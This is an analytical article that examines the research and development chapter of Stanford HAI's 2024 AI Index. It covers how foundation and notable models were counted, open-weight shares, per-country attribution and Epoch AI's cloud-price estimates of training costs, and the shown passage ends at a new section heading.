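# The research chapter of Stanford's 2024 AI Index: foundation models, open weights and training costs

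## The chapter, its sources and its main claims

The AI Index is an annual statistical report on artificial intelligence from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). The idea for it came from another Stanford project, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. The seventh edition, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, was published on 15 April 2024 and has about 500 pages in nine chapters, on subjects ranging from technical performance to public opinion. People still quote several numbers about the AI industry from Chapter 1, which covers research and development. The best known are the count of 149 "foundation models" for 2023, two thirds of them open, and the training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

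Nestor Maslej of Stanford edited the report. A steering committee leads the Index. Its co-directors in 2024 were Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, and its other members came from Stanford, Google, Salesforce and elsewhere. Stanford HAI writes for policymakers, researchers, executives, journalists and the general public. It calls the Index an independent initiative, but its supporting partners include Google and OpenAI, whose models the chapter counts and whose training costs it estimates. The partners also include the US National Science Foundation, the funder Open Philanthropy and the data company Quid.

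Most of the chapter's data comes from outside HAI. HAI took data on publications and patents from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, on software projects from GitHub, and on AI models from two databases. Understanding one of the chapter's numbers usually requires knowing how the supplier compiled the data.

### Models, weights and training compute

A model, as Stanford HAI uses the word, is a collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, whose values a computer learns during training. A large model has billions of them. GPT-4 is a model, while ChatGPT, the product that people type into, is a system. Developers typically start with random weights. They then run data through the model, measure the error in its output, and have the computer adjust every weight slightly to reduce that error, repeating these steps a great many times.

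Training a model produces a file of weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own machines and modify it. Everyone else has to send requests to the developer's servers, if the developer allows it. In the chapter's charts, "open" means that the developer has released the weights.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into finding those weights. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Some developers publish the total. Where they don't, the research institute Epoch AI, which supplied the chapter's compute figures, works it out in one of two ways, both set out in Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*. One way is to count the operations:

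compute = 2 × connections × 3 × training examples × passes through the data

The 2 stands for the multiplication and the addition that each connection in the network requires. The 3 is there because working out how to adjust the weights costs about twice as much as producing the output in the first place. To take an invented case, a model with a billion connections that goes once through 20 billion pieces of text needs 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The other way starts from the hardware:

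compute = training time × number of chips × peak speed of one chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. The chapter's cost estimates are also based on chips and hours.

Training AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took about 470 petaFLOP (a petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ FLOP). The original Transformer of 2017, whose design underlies nearly all of today's language models, took about 7,400. Gemini Ultra took 50 billion, roughly a hundred million times as much as AlexNet. A footnote in the chapter defines the FLOP correctly but then refers to a model's "FLOP rate", which can confuse even a careful reader. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, while a rate measures how fast a chip performs them.

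A foundation model, such as GPT-4 or Meta's Llama 2, is a large model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. While AlexNet only sorted pictures into categories, GPT-4 can translate, summarise and write code, and other companies build products on it.

### Two lists of models

HAI tracked two kinds of "frontier" model in the chapter and took each from a different list. Mixing up the lists is probably the easiest mistake to make with these figures.

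The chapter takes its foundation models from Ecosystem Graphs, a Stanford catalogue of datasets, models and applications and the links between them. In *Ecosystem Graphs*, Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues (2023) say that an entry must be socially salient, have outsized impact or represent a broader class (they wanted at least one music model, for instance). They call these criteria "imprecise and subjective" and say they tend to include too much rather than too little. They had to be selective because Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, already held more than 150,000 of them. The maintainers searched papers, news articles and press releases by hand and checked outside submissions. Different sizes of one model normally share an entry, so GPT-3 counts once. In March 2023 the catalogue had 128 models.

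HAI took its snapshot in early January 2024, so its count of 149 foundation models for 2023 includes only those that a fairly small group of people had found and thought worth documenting by then.

The chapter's data on notable models come from Epoch AI's database of machine learning models, which goes back to the 1950s. In early 2024 a model counted as notable if it improved on the best known result on a recognised benchmark, had more than 1,000 citations, mattered historically, or had significant use. When developers introduced a family of models together, Epoch AI typically left the smaller ones out of the statistics so that one design would not weigh too heavily. HAI's snapshot of the database dates from 1 January 2024.

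A model can be on the list of notable models without being on the list of foundation models. AlexNet is notable because it is among the most influential models ever built, but it could do only one task and came out years before the term "foundation model" was used. GraphCast, a newer weather forecasting model from Google DeepMind, is another example. Epoch AI cites it as a state-of-the-art model, but it only predicts weather, so it doesn't fit the definition of a foundation model.

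Conversely, Ecosystem Graphs includes a model that probably passes none of Epoch AI's four tests. It is a six-billion-parameter moderation model that the company Together released in March 2023 for its OpenChatKit chatbot software. It appears three rows below GPT-4 in the table that Bommasani and colleagues print, and the two models each count as one in a tally of foundation models.

Many other foundation models must also be missing from Epoch AI's list, which had 89 notable models for 2023, against 149 foundation models in the Stanford catalogue. Even if all 89 were foundation models, about 60 would still be missing.

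The lists are not fully independent, however. Epoch AI credits Stanford's Ecosystem Graphs as one of its sources for models, and in February 2024 it added a column marking which of its entries Ecosystem Graphs lists as foundation models. Agreement between the two lists is therefore slightly weaker evidence than agreement between two separate counts would be.

The notable-model figures are also hard to reproduce because the definition of "notable" has changed. By June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, the citation threshold had risen from 1,000 to 5,000, and "significant use" meant more than a million monthly users. A model could also qualify under a new criterion if its training compute cost over $1 million in 2023 dollars or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater. Epoch AI also keeps adding older models, so filtering today's database for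 notable models of 2023 would match the 2024 chapter's numbers only by chance. The foundation-model figures may have no later equivalent, because Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), the ninth edition, has a section on notable models but none on foundation models.

### The four claims

Four of the chapter's claims matter here:

1. Developers released more foundation models in 2023 than in 2022, and a larger share of them were open.
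2. Industry produced far more notable models than academia did.
3. Institutions in the United States produced more notable models than those of any other country.
4. The cost of training the leading models rose steeply.

The first claim is based on Ecosystem Graphs. The second and third are based on Epoch AI's list, but the chapter also charts sectors and countries using Ecosystem Graphs, so there are two different numbers for each (61 or 109 American models, for example, depending on the list). The fourth also uses Epoch AI's database, but only the few dozen large models for which the institute could find enough information about the hardware.

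The rest of the chapter is about research more widely. AI publications nearly tripled between 2010 and 2022, from about 88,000 a year to more than 240,000. China accounted for 61% of the AI patents granted in 2022. The chapter also covers conference attendance, the growing number of AI projects on GitHub, and whether developers will run out of text and images to train on.

### How HAI and the press presented the claims

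Some of the confusion about the chapter starts in HAI's own summaries, published on the day of release. In the launch article, Stanford HAI's *Inside The New AI Index* (2024), Maslej kept the two lists apart, giving industry's lead once for "significant machine learning systems" and once for foundation models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index* (2024), a digest of the report in 13 charts, mixes them up. It says that the United States has originated the majority of *notable* models since 2019, but the chapter says this about foundation models. On the web page for the chapter, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2024), two texts are swapped, so the heading about soaring patents appears above the number of American AI models. In the co-directors' message at the front of the report, Perrault and Clark write that the number of new "large language models" doubled, but the Stanford catalogue also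 covers models for music, video and speech.

The cost figures lost their main qualification almost at once. According to the chapter's highlights, GPT-4 used an estimated $78 million "worth of compute", which excludes the salaries of the people who built it, among other things. The launch article said that GPT-4 "cost $78 million to train", and Tech Brew (2024) reported it the same way four days later. VentureBeat kept the qualification for GPT-4 but dropped it for Gemini Ultra in the next sentence. Its picture captions also called Epoch AI's notable models "state-of-the-art", which is a stronger claim because a model can be notable for its citations alone.

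Other errors are plain misreadings of charts. The Decoder's *AI Index 2024 report shows industry dominance, rising costs, and US leadership* ranks Google first in 2023 with 18 foundation models, "followed by OpenAI (11)". In the chapter's chart, OpenAI has 7, behind Meta with 11 and Microsoft with 9. My best guess is that The Decoder confused two rankings, because OpenAI is second to Google in the total for 2019 to 2023, and HAI's 13-chart digest mentions only that total.

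*AI Trends in Depth*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, makes a more consequential mistake. It says the number of foundation models rose to 149 from 32 in 2022 and 9 in 2021, but those earlier figures count only open models. The totals were 72 and 27. The number therefore slightly more than doubled in a year, while the article's figures imply that it grew nearly fivefold. A reader without the chart would have no reason to doubt them.

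Stanford HAI issued a second version of the report in May 2024, and Maslej (2024) posted *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* on the preprint server arXiv the same month. The May version has the same figures for publications, patents, models and training costs as the April one. The only difference is in the description of the publication data, where "English- and Chinese-language" papers became "English-language" papers. The description now agrees with the appendix, which had already described an English-language subset.

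## Counting the models: openness, makers and countries

HAI counted 149 foundation models dated 2023 in its January 2024 copy of Ecosystem Graphs, then sorted them by access, developer type and country. The catalogue was HAI's only source on foundation models, so any gaps in it carry over into all of these figures.

### What one entry stands for

The maintainers check arXiv every day, as Bommasani and colleagues explain in the 2024 version of their paper, and follow the announcements of developers they already know. This will catch nearly anything from Google or Meta but can easily miss a company that publishes no paper and gets no attention in English. Representatives of the South Korean government contacted the maintainers about this problem, and a footnote in the chapter warns that the catalogue may undercount models from South Korea and China. HAI's chart of foundation models by country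 for 2023 includes no South Korean models.

An entry normally covers all sizes of a model, but the maintainers can split it if they think a difference matters. So 149 is the number of catalogue entries, and another team applying the same rules would probably get a different total.

Another problem with the growth figures is that the catalogue went online in March 2023, so its maintainers could record most of that year's models as they came out but had to add earlier ones afterwards. Maslej gives totals of 4 foundation models for 2019, 2 for 2020, 27 for 2021, 72 for 2022 and 149 for 2023. Two is implausibly low for 2020, the year of GPT-3, so the chapter's claim of nearly 38-fold growth since 2019 is unreliable. The doubling from 2022 to 2023 is more believable, though closer tracking may account for part of it.

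### Three kinds of access

The chapter groups models into three classes by access. Only the developer can use a "no access" model, such as Google's PaLM-E. A "limited access" model, such as GPT-4, stays on the developer's servers, and outsiders typically reach it through an API, which lets their software send it requests. An "open" model, such as Llama 2, is one whose weights the developer has released.

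Of the 149 foundation models released in 2023, 98 were open (65.8%), 23 had limited access (15.4%) and 28 had no access (18.8%). In 2022, 32 of 72 models were open (44.4%), and in 2021, 9 of 27 were (33.3%). The chapter's highlights give the 2023 open share as 65.7%, which is the same figure truncated instead of rounded.

The share of no-access models fell in 2023 because developers released more models of other kinds. The number of no-access models was 28 in both 2022 and 2023, while limited-access models rose from 12 to 23 and open models from 32 to 98. Open models therefore account for 66 of the 77-model increase.

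The UK's Competition and Markets Authority got a much lower figure from the same catalogue. Its September 2023 report put the open share at 42%, according to Bommasani and colleagues. The regulator looked at all the models in the catalogue, including those from earlier and less open years. But even across 2019 to 2023, at least 139 of the 254 models HAI counted were open, or about 55%. Late releases could explain some of this large increase over four months, and the two teams may also have treated missing labels differently. Labels can also change when developers revise their terms, as when Microsoft moved its Phi-2 model to a standard open-source licence after release.

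### Open weights are not open source

HAI calls the 98 models "open-source" in the highlights, and explains in its 13-chart digest that this means anyone can freely use and modify them. Llama 2, the chapter's example of an open model, doesn't fit that description.

Meta made Llama 2 free to download in July 2023, but under its own licence. Any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for separate permission to use it. The licence also forbids using the model's output to improve other large language models. Within days, the Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objected that this was not an open-source licence. Its definition does not allow a licence to discriminate against persons, groups or fields of use.

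OSI later wrote a definition specifically for AI, which also requires the training code and a detailed account of the training data. Few releases meet it. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) comes with the required information about data. The 65.8% is best read as the share of foundation models whose weights people can download, under whatever conditions.

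Later editions of the Index make finer distinctions. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) divides open weights into three classes: unrestricted, restricted use and noncommercial. It also separates models available through an API from those available only on a website or in an app, and adds classes for unreleased models and unknown cases. Llama 2 would presumably fall under restricted use.

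These editions apply the new classes to Epoch AI's notable models. The figures for 2024 were:

| Access to notable models of 2024 | Models |
|---|---|
| API | 20 |
| Open weights, restricted use | 11 |
| Unreleased | 10 |
| Open weights, unrestricted | 7 |
| Open weights, noncommercial | 6 |
| Hosted, no API | 5 |
| Unknown | 2 |
| Total | 61 |

The three open classes add up to 24 models, or 39%. This share is not directly comparable with the earlier shares of 33%, 44% and 66%. Those describe foundation models in the Stanford catalogue, while the 39% describes models that Epoch AI judged notable. Epoch AI's list favours record-setting and heavily used models, whose developers have the most to lose by giving them away. The switch of lists could therefore explain the entire apparent fall in 2024, from 66% to 39%.

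A trend can only be measured within a single list of models. In Epoch AI's data, API access has become steadily more common since 2020. It was the most common release type in 2025, at 45 of 95 models, followed by unrestricted open weights, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). This is compatible with the rise in open foundation models up to 2023, because many more developers can release open models while the companies with the strongest models keep them behind an API. Developers release training code even less often than open weights. They published it as open source for only 4 of the 95 models and withheld it for 80.

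### How far open models trail closed ones

Counting open models doesn't measure their quality, which HAI covered in the 2024 report's next chapter, on technical performance. Closed models outperformed open ones by a median of 24.2% on ten selected benchmarks. According to Stanford HAI's digest, the advantage ranged from 4.0% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, to 317.7% on AgentBench, which tests whether a model can carry out tasks step by step. These are relative differences, so the closed score on AgentBench was more than four times the open one. Because the range is so wide, the median depends heavily on which benchmarks HAI picked.

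The performance chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares open and closed models differently, using the Arena leaderboard. On Arena's site, people compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the leaderboard turns the votes into ratings similar to those in chess. In May 2023 the best closed model led the best open one by 174 points, or 15.2% by HAI's calculation. The lead was 7 points (0.5%) in August 2024 and 49 points in March 2026. HAI gives the March 2026 lead as 3.4% in the text and 3.3% in the highlights, probably because it divided by the open model's rating in one place and the closed model's in the other.

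Neither percentage means much, because the zero on a rating scale of this kind is arbitrary. Only the difference in points matters. If the Arena's ratings follow the usual chess formula, a model that leads by *d* points should win this share of the votes:

share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A 174-point lead then corresponds to winning about 73% of the time, a 7-point lead to 51% and a 49-point lead to 57%. By March 2026, voters preferred the best closed model to the best open one only somewhat more than half the time.

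Another approach is to measure the gap in time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score on an index that combines many benchmarks and looks up when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

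This kind of lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true lag may be longer. The lag also varies by skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer delay in cybersecurity than Raschka's overall figure for Kimi. Mozilla cites an average lag of about four months from Epoch AI's general capabilities index.

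The 24.2% gap from 2023 can't be converted into a time lag, so we can't tell from these sources whether it has since narrowed by HAI's original measure. The Arena ratings suggest that it has. The lag in months, quoted with its date, is the better figure for describing the present.

### Who makes the models, and where

The same models look rather different depending on the list. Maslej gives these figures for 2023:

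| | Foundation models | Notable models |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 108 | 51 |
| Academia | 28 | 15 |
| Industry and academia together | 9 | 21 |
| Government | 4 | 2 |
| **Total** | **149** | **89** |
| United States | 109 | 61 |
| China | 20 | 15 |
| United Kingdom | 8 | 4 |
| France | 1 | 8 |

Industry alone made 72% of the foundation models but only 51 of the 89 notable models (57%), mostly because a larger share of the notable models were joint projects. Universities contributed to 36 notable models (40%), 15 on their own and 21 jointly. They contributed to 25% of the foundation models. HAI attributes academia's weak position largely to the cost of training.

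The ranking of companies depends on whether subsidiaries are counted separately. Google has the most foundation models for 2023, with 18, but HAI lists its subsidiary DeepMind separately, with 2. The split makes a bigger difference for 2019 to 2023, when Google has 40 models and DeepMind has 15. The 2025 and 2026 editions count DeepMind's work as Google's. Nonprofit developers such as the Allen Institute for AI have their own colour in the company chart but no category in the sector chart, so HAI must have put their models under another heading.

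France ranks third for notable models, with eight, but has only one foundation model, the same number as Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and Taiwan. A claim about "French AI models in 2023" could therefore be off by a factor of eight if it uses the wrong list.

### Why the countries add up to too many

HAI assigns a model to a country if at least one of the researchers behind it works at an institution there, regardless of nationality. For an international organisation, HAI uses the country of its headquarters unless the paper gives a more specific location. A model counts once for each country, however many authors work there. If fifty people in California and one in Paris write a paper, the model counts once for the United States and once for France.

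This means that one model can appear in several national totals. The fourteen countries in the chart of foundation models add up to 157:

109 + 20 + 8 + 4 + 3 + (4 × 2) + (5 × 1) = 157

That is eight more than the actual number of models, 149. The excess is much larger for notable models, where the ten countries in the chart have 109 credits for 89 models. The full sum is at least 117, because the chart leaves out some EU countries. HAI credits the European Union with 21 notable models, and France and Germany can account for at most 13 of them, so the missing countries must have at least eight more credits.

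The American share can be stated in two ways. US institutions had a part in 69% of the notable models of 2023 (61 of 89), but they hold at most 52% of the country credits (61 of 117 or more), because a model with makers in several countries is credited to each. Both figures are defensible as long as it's clear which one is meant. Adding up the country totals counts some models more than once, and a comparison like "61 to 15" can include the same model on both sides. Splitting each model evenly among its countries would give shares that add up to 100%, but this requires the underlying list as well as HAI's charts.

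### Past years keep changing

Epoch AI goes on adding older models to its database and revising its criteria, so each edition of the Index has a different history. The 2024 edition used a snapshot from 1 January 2024, the 2025 edition one from 17 March 2025 and the 2026 edition one from 12 February 2026. The later numbers here come from the charts of models by access type:

| Notable models from | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
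|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | | 51 | 37 |
| 2022 | | 86 | 91 |
| 2023 | 89 | 105 | 119 |
| 2024 | | 61 | 98 |
| 2025 | | | 95 |

The count for 2023 rose by a third in two years, and the 2024 count rose by 61% in eleven months. The counts for some older years fell, 2018's the most. A stricter citation threshold could explain these declines.

These revisions can substantially change a reported trend. In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI reported fewer notable models in 2024 than in 2023, and its access chart showed a drop from 105 to 61, or 42%. HAI suggested that larger training runs, more complex technology and the difficulty of finding new approaches might be responsible, but also said that Epoch AI might have missed models from some countries. A year later, the revised figures showed a drop from 119 to 98, or 18%, which is less than half as many models as the drop first reported.

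The 2026 edition again reports a decline, from 98 to 95. Adding four models to the later count would turn that into an increase. The 2023 count rose by 16 models between its first and second appearance, and the 2024 count rose by 37, so the next edition will probably no longer show a decline.

Comparing figures across editions is no safer. The 2025 edition gave the United States 40 notable models for 2024 and China 15. The 2026 edition gives them 50 and 30 for 2025, yet Stanford HAI writes that releases fell in all major geographic areas that year. If so, the revised 2024 figures must be above 50 for the United States and above 30 for China, which means Epoch AI must have more than doubled its Chinese count for 2024 after the 2025 edition came out.

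The 2025 figures are therefore provisional too. They include 50 notable models from the United States, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. Industry alone produced 87 of the 95 models (91.6%), industry and academia together produced 5, and academia alone produced one. The 2025 edition had found no purely academic models for 2024, but HAI cautioned that this meant only that Epoch AI had not identified any, since academic papers can take years to gain recognition. Universities also contribute to joint projects. Tsinghua University in Beijing had a share in four notable models of 2025, at least three of which must have involved a partner outside academia, because only one model that year was purely academic.

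## Estimating training cost from cloud rental prices

AI developers rarely publish their training costs. As an exception, Maslej cites OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's remark that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. HAI published its first cost estimates in 2023 and sought better ones from Epoch AI for the 2024 edition. Ben Cottier and Robi Rahman led the work at Epoch AI.

Maslej concludes that rising costs have "effectively excluded universities" from developing their own leading foundation models. The chapter cites the National AI Research Resource as the remedy. In an executive order of October 2023, President Biden planned this pool of computing power and data for researchers outside industry. The US National Science Foundation opened a pilot version in January 2024, which continued after President Trump revoked the order a year later.

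The estimates come from one multiplication:

cost = price of a chip-hour × number of chips × hours of training

A chip-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. Its price is what a cloud company charges to rent the chip for that hour, including electricity, networking and the company's margin. Multiplying the number of chip-hours by this price gives roughly what it would have cost to rent the hardware for the final training run, which produced the released model. The estimate leaves out staff, earlier experiments and failed attempts.

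### Which models have an estimate

Epoch AI began with the models in its database released since 1 September 2015, its starting date for the era of large-scale machine learning. It kept each model that used more training compute than the median for models released up to a year before or after it. This left 138 models, and Epoch AI found enough information to estimate the cost of 48.

The median is a low threshold, since about half of all models exceed it. HAI's chart of all the estimates therefore includes modest research models such as SciBERT, which processes scientific text, as well as Gemini Ultra. The omission of the other 90 models probably matters more. A model is left out if its developer keeps the hardware secret and nobody else reports it. Anthropic's Claude 2, for example, is labeled in HAI's chart of training compute but not in its charts of cost.

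*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) later used a stricter rule, keeping only models that were among the ten largest by compute when they came out. It is also the fullest account of the cloud-price method. Maslej is a co-author and the AI Index funded the study with a grant, so it isn't an independent check on the chapter.

### Finding the chip-hours

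Epoch AI searched papers, press releases and technical reports for the type of chip, the number of chips and the length of training. If it found both the number of chips and the length of training, it multiplied them to get the total chip time. Otherwise, it could calculate chip time by dividing the training compute by the chip's peak speed and utilisation.

Utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves, is often a guess. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to filling gaps in the database, large runs typically reach 30% to 50%, and staff estimate the figure from comparable models when a developer doesn't report it. Assuming 30% instead of 50% raises the estimated cost by two thirds.

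### Choosing a price

Epoch AI took the prices from old Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud web pages saved in the Internet Archive. It matched each model with the cloud company its developer most likely used, such as Google Cloud for Google's labs and Azure for OpenAI. The dataset for the follow-up paper has only 90 rental prices for 24 types of chip between 2015 and 2023, an average of fewer than four per type.

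To decide which date's rental price to use, Epoch AI subtracted the training time and another two months from the model's publication date. If it didn't know the training time, it used the median of about 33 days. Cottier and colleagues call the two months "an educated guess". The guess is too short for GPT-4. OpenAI released the model in March 2023 and trained it for about three months, so the method uses a price from October 2022. But training finished in August 2022, so it must have started around May. The error probably has little effect on the estimate, because the recorded prices changed slowly.

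Cloud companies charge less per hour to customers who commit to renting for longer. Epoch AI used the rate for a three-year commitment, even though training runs usually last weeks or months, because it seemed closest to what a developer would pay. Epoch had asked several cloud companies for quotes and found that prices were negotiable and could be far below the published ones. The choice is sensible, but it depends on what Cottier and colleagues describe as "a few custom quotes".

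When the right price was missing, Epoch AI used the nearest substitute:

- If there was no price for the right date, it took one for the same chip and cloud company from another date.
- If that company had no price for the chip at all, it took another company's.
- If there was no three-year rate, it applied the company's average discount to a different rate.
- If there was no price for the exact version of a chip, it used the price of the general type, such as "NVIDIA A100".

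HAI doesn't identify the models that needed a substitute. With so few prices on record, many probably did.

The last step was to adjust for inflation. The chapter doesn't give the base year, but the follow-up paper uses 2023 dollars.

BLOOM-176B, an open language model from 2022, is a good example because its developers published the chip-hours. They used 1,161,261 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, equivalent to running a cluster of 384 chips for 126 days. Cottier and colleagues estimate the cloud cost at $1.99 million, which implies this price:

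$1,990,000 / 1,161,261 = $1.71 per chip-hour

### The inputs for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra

HAI estimates that GPT-4 cost $78,352,034 to train and Gemini Ultra $191,400,000, but the chapter doesn't give the chip-hours or hourly prices behind these totals. Readers can roughly reconstruct them from other Epoch AI figures.

OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's training hardware, and much of what outsiders believe about it comes from a leak. *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, a report by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, relies on "many sources" that it doesn't name and calculates the cost of training on A100s. Epoch AI says its own compute estimate for GPT-4 depends on secondhand reporting of the hardware and training time. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives the training time as 90 to 100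 days.

The number of chips follows from another of Epoch AI's estimates. Cottier and colleagues calculate that buying GPT-4's hardware outright would have cost $800 million. They price an A100 at $15,000, then multiply by 1.66 for the rest of the server and by 1.23 for the network, which makes about $30,600 per chip. Dividing $800 million by this gives roughly 26,000 chips, close to the 25,000 in widely repeated but unconfirmed reports. With 25,000 chips, the sum is:

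25,000 chips × 24 hours × 90 to 100 days = 54 to 60 million chip-hours

HAI's $78 million estimate for GPT-4 then works out to $1.31 to $1.45 per chip-hour, less than the $1.71 for BLOOM, which used the same type of chip. At BLOOM's rate, GPT-4 would have cost $92 million to $103 million.

Different hourly prices could also explain why other estimates of GPT-4's rental cost are lower. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* reports about $63 million, which works out to $1.05 to $1.17 per chip-hour if the run was the size calculated here. *Report on frontier model training* estimates about $60 million, assuming a rental commitment much longer than the run.

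Google was slightly more open about Gemini Ultra. It disclosed that it had used its own TPU v4 chips, but not how many or for how long. Data Center Dynamics reports that Google expected hardware faults that silently corrupt data to affect training every week or two, which gives a clue to the scale.

Epoch AI therefore estimated Gemini Ultra's compute partly from what was known about the hardware and partly from benchmark scores. For the estimate from scores, it fitted a curve to the results of models with known compute and used the curve to estimate how much compute a model with Gemini Ultra's scores would probably have needed. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

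A TPU v4 can perform at most 275 trillion operations per second. At the usual 30% to 50% utilisation, Gemini Ultra's 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take between 101 and 168 million chip-hours. The estimated cost of $191,400,000 therefore implies a price of $1.14 to $1.89 per chip-hour. The total is round, which suggests that Epoch AI multiplied rounded inputs. These could have been, for example, 132 million chip-hours at $1.45 or 110 million at $1.74, which both give exactly this total.

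| | GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Type of chip | A100 (third-party reports) | TPU v4 (disclosed) |
| Number of chips | About 25,000 (third-party reports) | Not disclosed |
| Training time | 90–100 days (estimate) | Not disclosed |
| Training compute | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP (inferred from hardware and time) | 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP (inferred from test scores and hardware) |
| Chip-hours | 54–60 million (reconstructed) | 101–168 million (reconstructed) |
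| Price per chip-hour | $1.31–1.45 (reconstructed) | $1.14–1.89 (reconstructed) |
| HAI's cost estimate | $78,352,034 | $191,400,000 |

The code and price data that Cottier and colleagues published on GitHub are a good starting point for finding the exact inputs. Epoch AI's database also has columns for chip-hours and cloud cost. In the March 2026 copy at DataHub, only the file of frontier models has both columns, and dividing the cost by the chip-hours gives the hourly price per chip. The entries may have changed since HAI used them.

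Giving GPT-4's cost to the dollar makes it look far more certain than it is. Cottier and colleagues consider their chip-hour figures accurate to within about a factor of three. That uncertainty alone means GPT-4 could have cost anywhere from $26 million to $235 million. Epoch AI has since used ranges for the same kind of calculation, assuming 40,000 to 100,000 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour for OpenAI's later GPT-4.5.

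### Comparing the estimates with known bills

Cottier and colleagues found only two models for which they could compare an estimate with a reported cost.

One was BLOOM, whose developers reported a cost of $3 million for the whole project, including experiments and smaller models. The final run used 37.24% of the project's energy. Energy use is only a rough guide to cost, but if the run also accounted for 37.24% of a €3 million grant, it cost about $1.2 million, and the cloud estimate of $1.99 million is about two thirds too high. The developers elsewhere valued the project at the equivalent of $2–5 million in cloud computing. The same share of that would be $0.7 million to $1.9 million, so the estimate is slightly above the top of the range.

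The other was OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. The training logbook lists a running cost of $2,500 an hour, and training took 793.5 hours, for a total of $1.98 million. The cloud estimate was $1.5 million, about a quarter lower. Cottier and colleagues suggest that either the cluster cost more per hour than they assumed or the logbook's figure was only approximate.

These are fairly good results for such a simple method, and the errors go in opposite directions. But the developers of both models had disclosed their hardware use, so the comparisons mainly test the hourly price. Epoch AI also had to estimate the chip-hours for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, and the comparisons don't show how accurate those estimates are.

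### How to read the cost series

HAI's main cost chart has ten models:

| Model | Year | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | $930 |
| BERT-Large | 2018 | $3,288 |
| RoBERTa Large | 2019 | $160,018 |
| GPT-3 175B | 2020 | $4,324,883 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG 530B | 2021 | $6,405,653 |
| LaMDA | 2022 | $1,319,586 |
| PaLM 540B | 2022 | $12,389,056 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | $78,352,034 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | $3,931,897 |
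| Gemini Ultra | 2023 | $191,400,000 |

Nearly all of the increase comes from longer runs on more chips. "Attention Is All You Need" reports training the Transformer on eight chips for three and a half days, or 672 chip-hours, so $930 works out to about $1.38 per chip-hour. That is within the range reconstructed for GPT-4, which used more than 80,000 times as many chip-hours.

Chips also performed far more computation per hour by the end of the period. Gemini Ultra cost about 206,000 times as much to train as the Transformer but used nearly 7 million times as much compute, so the cost per operation fell by a factor of about 33.

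The chapter also plots cost against compute, and Maslej finds a "direct correlation" between them. This is close to inevitable, because both depend on chip-hours. Gemini Ultra's estimated cost and compute are both 2.4 times GPT-4's. If Epoch AI's compute figure for Gemini Ultra is wrong, the cost estimate is probably wrong by about the same factor.

Comparing the first and last rows exaggerates how fast costs rose. A 206,000-fold increase between June 2017 and December 2023 works out to 6.6-fold growth per year. Cottier and colleagues apply the same cloud-price method to the ten largest models at each point in time and find 2.5-fold growth per year, or less than 400-fold over the same period. The Transformer was influential but cheap to train even for 2017, so it is a poor starting point for measuring the cost of the largest models.

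The series shows a steep rise in the cost of the most expensive models, not of typical ones. Llama 2 70B came out in the same year as GPT-4 and cost a twentieth as much to train, which was also less than GPT-3 had cost three years earlier. LaMDA cost less than a third as much as GPT-3.

This distinction also matters for HAI's argument about universities. Rental prices suit that argument because a university without its own cluster would have to rent one, though it might not get the three-year rate for a three-month run. On these figures, universities clearly could not afford to train a model like GPT-4, but a large group with public support might have managed one costing a few million dollars. A research collaboration trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer, roughly the kind of help the National AI Research Resource is supposed to offer. But GPT-4, which finished training only weeks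 after BLOOM's release, took about fifty times as many chip-hours. A public resource would need to give a single project that much more computing time to support even one final run on GPT-4's scale.

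## Checking the cost figures against other measures and later models

Most developers of the largest models don't pay public cloud prices, because they own their hardware or have a private agreement with a cloud company. Seven weeks after the 2024 AI Index came out, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues announced new estimates that start from the price of the hardware, in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024). They later revised the full paper, which now covers 41 models instead of 45. A few percentages changed slightly, but the main growth rate stayed the same.

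### Pricing the hardware that a run uses up

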